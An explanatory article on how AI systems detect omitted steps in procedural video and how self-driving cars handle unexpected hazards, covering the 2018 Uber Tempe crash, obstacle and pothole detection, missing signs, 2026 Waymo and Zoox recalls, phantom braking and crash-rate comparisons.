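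Researchers study omitted steps in recordings of people following instructions. A cook who forgets the salt and goes on to stir the soup does nothing that looks strange. *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (2025) says ordinary video anomaly detection is not enough because an action can be plausible by itself and still be a mistake at that point in the task.

Several datasets, including EgoPER and the cooking dataset CaptainCook4D, pair videos with written instructions. According to *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (2025), EgoPER labels omitted steps separately from added steps, modified steps, slips and corrections.

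Other tests concentrate on mistakes that are visible when they happen. *EgoOops* (2024) asked volunteers to make deliberate mistakes in carrying out steps, but left skipped and reordered steps to future work. *EgoErrorVQA* (2026) gives a model the written procedure along with the video. It illustrates six types of error, including spilling milk and using tape instead of glue, but none is a skipped step. A model may therefore get a good overall score for detecting mistakes even if it can't detect skipped steps.

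To detect an omission, a system needs a list of expected steps that separates required steps from optional ones. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026) points out that some steps labelled in Ego-Exo4D, a large collection of recorded activities, are not essential to the task. A detector that treated every labelled step as required would raise an alarm whenever someone skipped an optional one.

The system also needs a deadline for deciding that a step has been skipped. One of the errors in *EgoErrorVQA* is chopping cilantro before adding tomatoes to the pan, when the recipe gives the opposite order. While the cook is chopping, nobody can tell whether the tomatoes will be added late or not at all. The deadline could be the end of the recording, a later step that makes the missing one impossible, or a time limit.

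Suppose that people skip a certain step 2% of the time, and that otherwise it comes 20 seconds after the previous one on average, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds and a bell-curve distribution. If the step hasn't happened after *t* seconds, the chance that the person has skipped it is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × *S*(*t*)),

where *S*(*t*) is the share of correct performances in which the step takes longer than *t*.

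| Time without the step | Correct performances still waiting | Chance that the person skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 50% | 4% |
| 30 seconds | 2.3% | 47% |
| 35 seconds | 0.1% | 94% |

The video may look the same throughout, so a missing step can be detected only by comparing the time elapsed with the usual timing. A deadline of 30 seconds would cause a false alarm in 2.3% of correct performances of this step, and in about 21% of correct performances of a task with ten such steps. A later deadline would cause fewer false alarms, but might leave no time to correct the mistake.

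This calculation assumes that the system recognises the step whenever it happens. If the system misses 5% of correctly performed steps, the chance that an undetected step was really skipped never rises above 29%, however long the system waits, because missed detections outnumber skipped steps.

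## What happens when a self-driving car meets the unexpected?

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The car was then roughly 100 metres away, travelling at 45 mph. At that speed, a car on a dry road needs about 30 metres to stop once the brakes are fully on.

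The system tracked her until the impact, but its label for her kept changing. It first classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. The software used an object's label and past movement to predict its path, but whenever the label changed, it stopped using the earlier movement. Suppose a woman walks towards the car's lane at 1.4 metres per second. After one second, the record shows that she has moved 1.4 metres. If the label then changes, the system has only a single position to use, which can't show any movement. Smart Cities Dive also links the changing labels to the failure to predict her path.

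The software made no allowance for people crossing where she did. The NTSB found that its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). Yet people were known to cross there. The median had brick paths that looked like a walkway, although signs forbade crossing. The city later counted 66 pedestrians in one day along about 500 feet of the road, though a nearby musical event had probably raised the number.

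The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent it by braking. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the person in the driver's seat to take over. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The Volvo's own system for avoiding pedestrians was switched off, as it always was during Uber's tests. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

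So the sensors worked, but the software failed to settle on a label, predict her path or brake.

### Finding obstacles without naming them

One way to detect unfamiliar objects is to have the segmenter also give every pixel a novelty score. Most of these scores are the same ones used for whole images, such as the negative of the largest logit. If a mattress is lying in the road, its pixels should match "road", "car" and "person" poorly and show up as a patch of high scores.

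Scoring pixels separately causes false alarms along the edges of ordinary objects. Where a car meets the road, the evidence is split between two categories, so the largest logit drops and a thin outline of high novelty scores appears around the car. Newer segmenters reduce this problem by proposing whole regions and labelling each one. A pixel then counts as novel if it belongs to no region with a known label.

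Two public benchmarks test these methods. Fishyscapes pastes unfamiliar objects into street photographs and also uses real photographs of small items left on roads. The real photographs are important because a detector could learn to spot traces of pasting. SegmentMeIfYouCan uses only real photographs. One of its tests has 100 images in which unfamiliar things, such as animals or unusual vehicles, can appear anywhere in the scene, and another covers obstacles on the road ahead.

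Both benchmarks report average precision, which is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an obstacle, averaged over different detection rates. AUROC would overstate performance because obstacles, like small factory defects, cover so few pixels. By 2024, the best methods had passed 90% average precision on both of SegmentMeIfYouCan's tests. That is a strong result, but a few hundred photographs are too few to estimate how often a detector would raise a false alarm over thousands of hours of driving.

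This defence would probably not have saved the woman in Tempe. "Person" and "bicycle" are both standard categories in street scenes, so neither would have looked novel. The software needed a way to track her regardless of how it classified her.

Lidar can show a self-driving car that something solid, a metre and a half tall, is 40 metres ahead, even if the car cannot identify it. An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates the chance that each is full. Suppose a cell is as likely to be full as empty, and a laser return from it is four times as likely if the cell is full than if it is empty. One return raises the chance that the cell is full to 80%, a second to 94% and a third to 98%. A pulse that passes straight through is evidence that the cell is empty.

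Occupancy prediction does something similar with a neural network that uses camera images to estimate which cells are full, including some that the cameras can't see. The correct answers for training usually come from lidar, whose laser pulses bounce off an object whether or not anyone has labelled it. Unlike an object detector, the network therefore isn't trained to treat unlisted objects as background. The occupancy network can still get an unusual shape wrong because it learned from the shapes in its training data.

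Thin objects are difficult even for lidar. If its beams are 0.2 degrees apart, the gap between them is about 10 centimetres at 30 metres, so a horizontal chain one centimetre thick has only about a one in ten chance of being hit. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued the recall in 2025 after 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024. Nobody was hurt. Thin shapes may not fully explain the collisions, since regulators said that several of the incidents they were investigating involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

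Geometry also gives little indication of whether an object matters. A plastic bag and a rock of the same size fill the same cells, but a car should brake only for the rock.

### Holes and missing signs

A hole in the road is much harder to detect than an object of the same size. A box sticks up into the path of the laser beams, but the beams reach the road at a shallow angle, so most of them pass over a hole and land on the road beyond.

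For a sensor at height *H*, a hole of width *W* at a much larger distance *D* spans a vertical angle of about *HW*/*D*² radians, while a box of height *B* spans about *B*/*D*. Doubling the distance therefore halves the box's angle but cuts the hole's to a quarter. The table compares a hole half a metre wide with a box half a metre tall, for a sensor two metres above the road.

| Distance | Angle filled by the box | Angle filled by the hole | Depth visible on the hole's far wall |
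|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 2.8° | 0.53° | 10 cm |
| 30 metres | 0.95° | 0.06° | 3 cm |
| 50 metres | 0.57° | 0.02° | 2 cm |

With lidar beams 0.2 degrees apart, four or five rows hit the box at 30 metres. There is about a 30% chance that even one row hits the inside of the hole, and it would land only a few centimetres below the road surface, which is easy to confuse with a bump or a measurement error. A car at 45 mph covers 30 metres in a second and a half, and needs nearly all of that distance to stop.

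A system can instead look for missing ground. It estimates the road's surface from nearby returns, works out where each beam should land and flags places where the expected returns are absent or too far away. This works better for a wide stretch of washed-out road than for a pothole. But wet or very dark asphalt also reflects little light back at a shallow angle, and still water can reflect a pulse away from the sensor. A missing return may therefore mean that the road is gone or only that it is wet or dark. In a camera image, a hole can likewise look like a shadow or a patch of fresh tar.

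A missing sign leaves nothing unusual to see, so the car needs a record that the sign should be there, just as an inspection system needs a record that a tray should hold four pins. Many self-driving cars carry this record as a detailed map. Uber's test system, for example, could drive itself only on routes the company had already mapped. A car with such a map works out its exact position, calculates which signs and lane markings should be in view, and checks whether its cameras and lidar detect them.

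When a car doesn't detect a sign that is on its map, someone may have removed the sign, a lorry may be hiding it, or the detector may have missed it. Suppose that 1 sign in 1,000 has disappeared since the company made the map, and that a passing car fails to detect a standing sign 10% of the time. The table shows how the evidence that a sign is gone grows as several cars pass without detecting it.

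| Cars that passed without detecting the sign | Chance that it is gone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 91% |

A fleet can therefore find missing signs much more reliably than a single car. The calculation assumes that the cars' errors are independent, which isn't true if a tree hides the sign from all of them.

If vandals steal a stop sign, a car whose map shows it can still stop, though a human driver new to the area might not. A map is less helpful when the road has changed for good reason. If a crew closes a lane with cones for one night, the map still shows the lane as open, and the car has to follow the cones instead.

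### The recalls of 2026

Companies report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. For robotaxis, a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive. The table lists the main recalls of 2026 that involved unexpected conditions. Zoox is Amazon's robotaxi company.

| Recall | Vehicles | Did the car perceive the hazard? | Did it make a bad decision? |
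|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, flooded roads (May) | 3,791 | Yes | Yes |
| Waymo, freeway construction (July): Phoenix | 3,871 | No | Not the stated cause |
| Waymo, freeway construction (July): San Francisco Bay Area | Same recall | Unclear | Unclear |
| Zoox, heavy smoke (July) | 105 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes (November) | 4,488 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Waymo, manual traffic control (November) | 4,488 | Yes, then lost sight of it | Yes |

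The flood is the clearest failure to decide. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water then swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Sensors above a flood measure the water's surface, not its depth, so the software may have been unable to determine whether the car could get through. The filing gives no reason why the car slowed down instead of stopping. Waymo's immediate response was to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

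The construction-zone recall combines two kinds of failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that its cars did not recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix and drove past them into construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The filing attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", which leaves unclear whether prioritisation, recognition or both failed.

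Passenger Elliot Slade told CBS San Francisco that his Waymo sped through a construction zone in May with signs, lights and police nearby, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. His account suggests that there was plenty to perceive in this case, but he couldn't know what the software had detected.

Waymo had updated every affected car by 29 June so that the car would recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when it might be in one. The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended freeway trips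 nationwide. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that the company attributed the incidents to "unusual circumstances", which could cover either kind of failure. Waymo was still working on a remedy.

One event that preceded the ban is easier to interpret. Californian police sometimes slow all the traffic on a freeway by weaving a patrol car across the lanes with its lights on. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a Waymo that tried to pass one of these rolling roadblocks. The car must have detected the police vehicle, since it tried to go around it, but apparently treated it as slow traffic instead of an instruction to stay back. A novelty detector might not have helped, because police cars and open lanes are both familiar. The patrol car's behaviour was unusual, and the software needed to know what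 it meant.

The recall over manual traffic control followed a crash on 8 May. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the fullest account. A Waymo stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The car had detected the officer's signal but didn't keep following it once the officer was out of view. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November.

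This resembles a deletion, except that the officer was only hidden. A person assumes that someone who disappears behind a passing bus is still there. Software has to store that assumption explicitly, with a rule for how long to keep it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a similar, earlier defect could, in rare cases, cause a stopped Zoox to lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. In Tempe, Uber's software still detected the pedestrian but had stopped using the record of her movement.

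The cause is least clear in the Zoox smoke recall. On 20 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty Zoox met heavy smoke hiding a fire scene that nobody had yet coned off. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator then helped it to reverse. The report describes software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which covers both perception and decision-making, and leaves the cause field blank. The late braking suggests that the car eventually detected something, but this could have been the smoke, a fire engine or a person.

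Zoox says this was its only event of the kind. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, had already told self-driving companies in a letter that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", according to Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*. A city's fire brigade attends fires every day, even if any one car seldom encounters one. Other failures happen in familiar situations. NHTSA is also investigating nearly 3,000 Waymo cars over passing stopped school buses, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

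### The cost of caution

A car could avoid many of these failures by stopping whenever it was in doubt, but needless stops are dangerous too. If *p* is the chance that an obstacle is real, *C* the cost of hitting it and *B* the cost of braking for nothing, braking is worthwhile when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *C*).

If a collision is 99 times as bad as a needless hard stop, the car should brake whenever the chance of a real obstacle is above 1%. Near that threshold, about 99 in 100 stops would be needless.

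Even a very accurate detector would sometimes make the car brake for nothing. If it checked the road ten times a second and raised a false alarm once in a million checks, there would be a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving. Requiring several detections in a row would remove many of these errors, but a car going 45 mph travels 10 metres if it waits half a second.

Waymo and Zoox vehicles have caused dozens of injuries to test drivers, including sprains and whiplash, according to a TechCrunch investigation based on workplace-safety records and summarised in Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, adds that some drivers needed months off work. The true number of injuries may be higher, because employers have to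 report only certain kinds.

Some of these stops had causes other than vision errors. Zoox contractors told TechCrunch that the software sometimes shut down, which made the car stop abruptly. Engadget also cites researchers at the University of California, Irvine, who found that self-driving cars often make dangerous stops for harmless objects at the side of the road. In those cases the object is real, but the car misjudges whether it matters. NHTSA investigated phantom braking in Tesla's driving software for four years.

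### How do the crash rates compare with human drivers'?

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars crash less often than people do. Engadget reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that they had about 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025. Waymo's own figures from 2026 show 92% to 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury. The two results measure different things, but the first deserves more weight because it doesn't come from the company.

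The result doesn't extend to Tesla's robotaxis, which had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin, Texas, according to Engadget.

Crash rates also leave out most of the events in the recalls. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn, so they don't count towards its crash rate, although any of them could have killed a construction worker. Nearly all driving is in ordinary traffic, so a low crash rate shows that the cars handle those conditions well but gives much less information about how they handle a burst water main or an officer waving a torch.

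Unexpected situations can also affect many robotaxis at once. Human drivers differ, so a confusing set of cones will mislead only some of them. Waymo's cars share their software, and seven of them entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on the same day. As the fleet grows, one badly marked road could mislead far more cars before anyone intervenes.

Part of Waymo's safety record comes from keeping its cars away from conditions they handle badly. The company responded to the flood by restricting where its cars could go in bad weather, and to the construction-zone incidents by suspending freeway trips. These restrictions are sensible, but they work only for hazards that someone has already identified.
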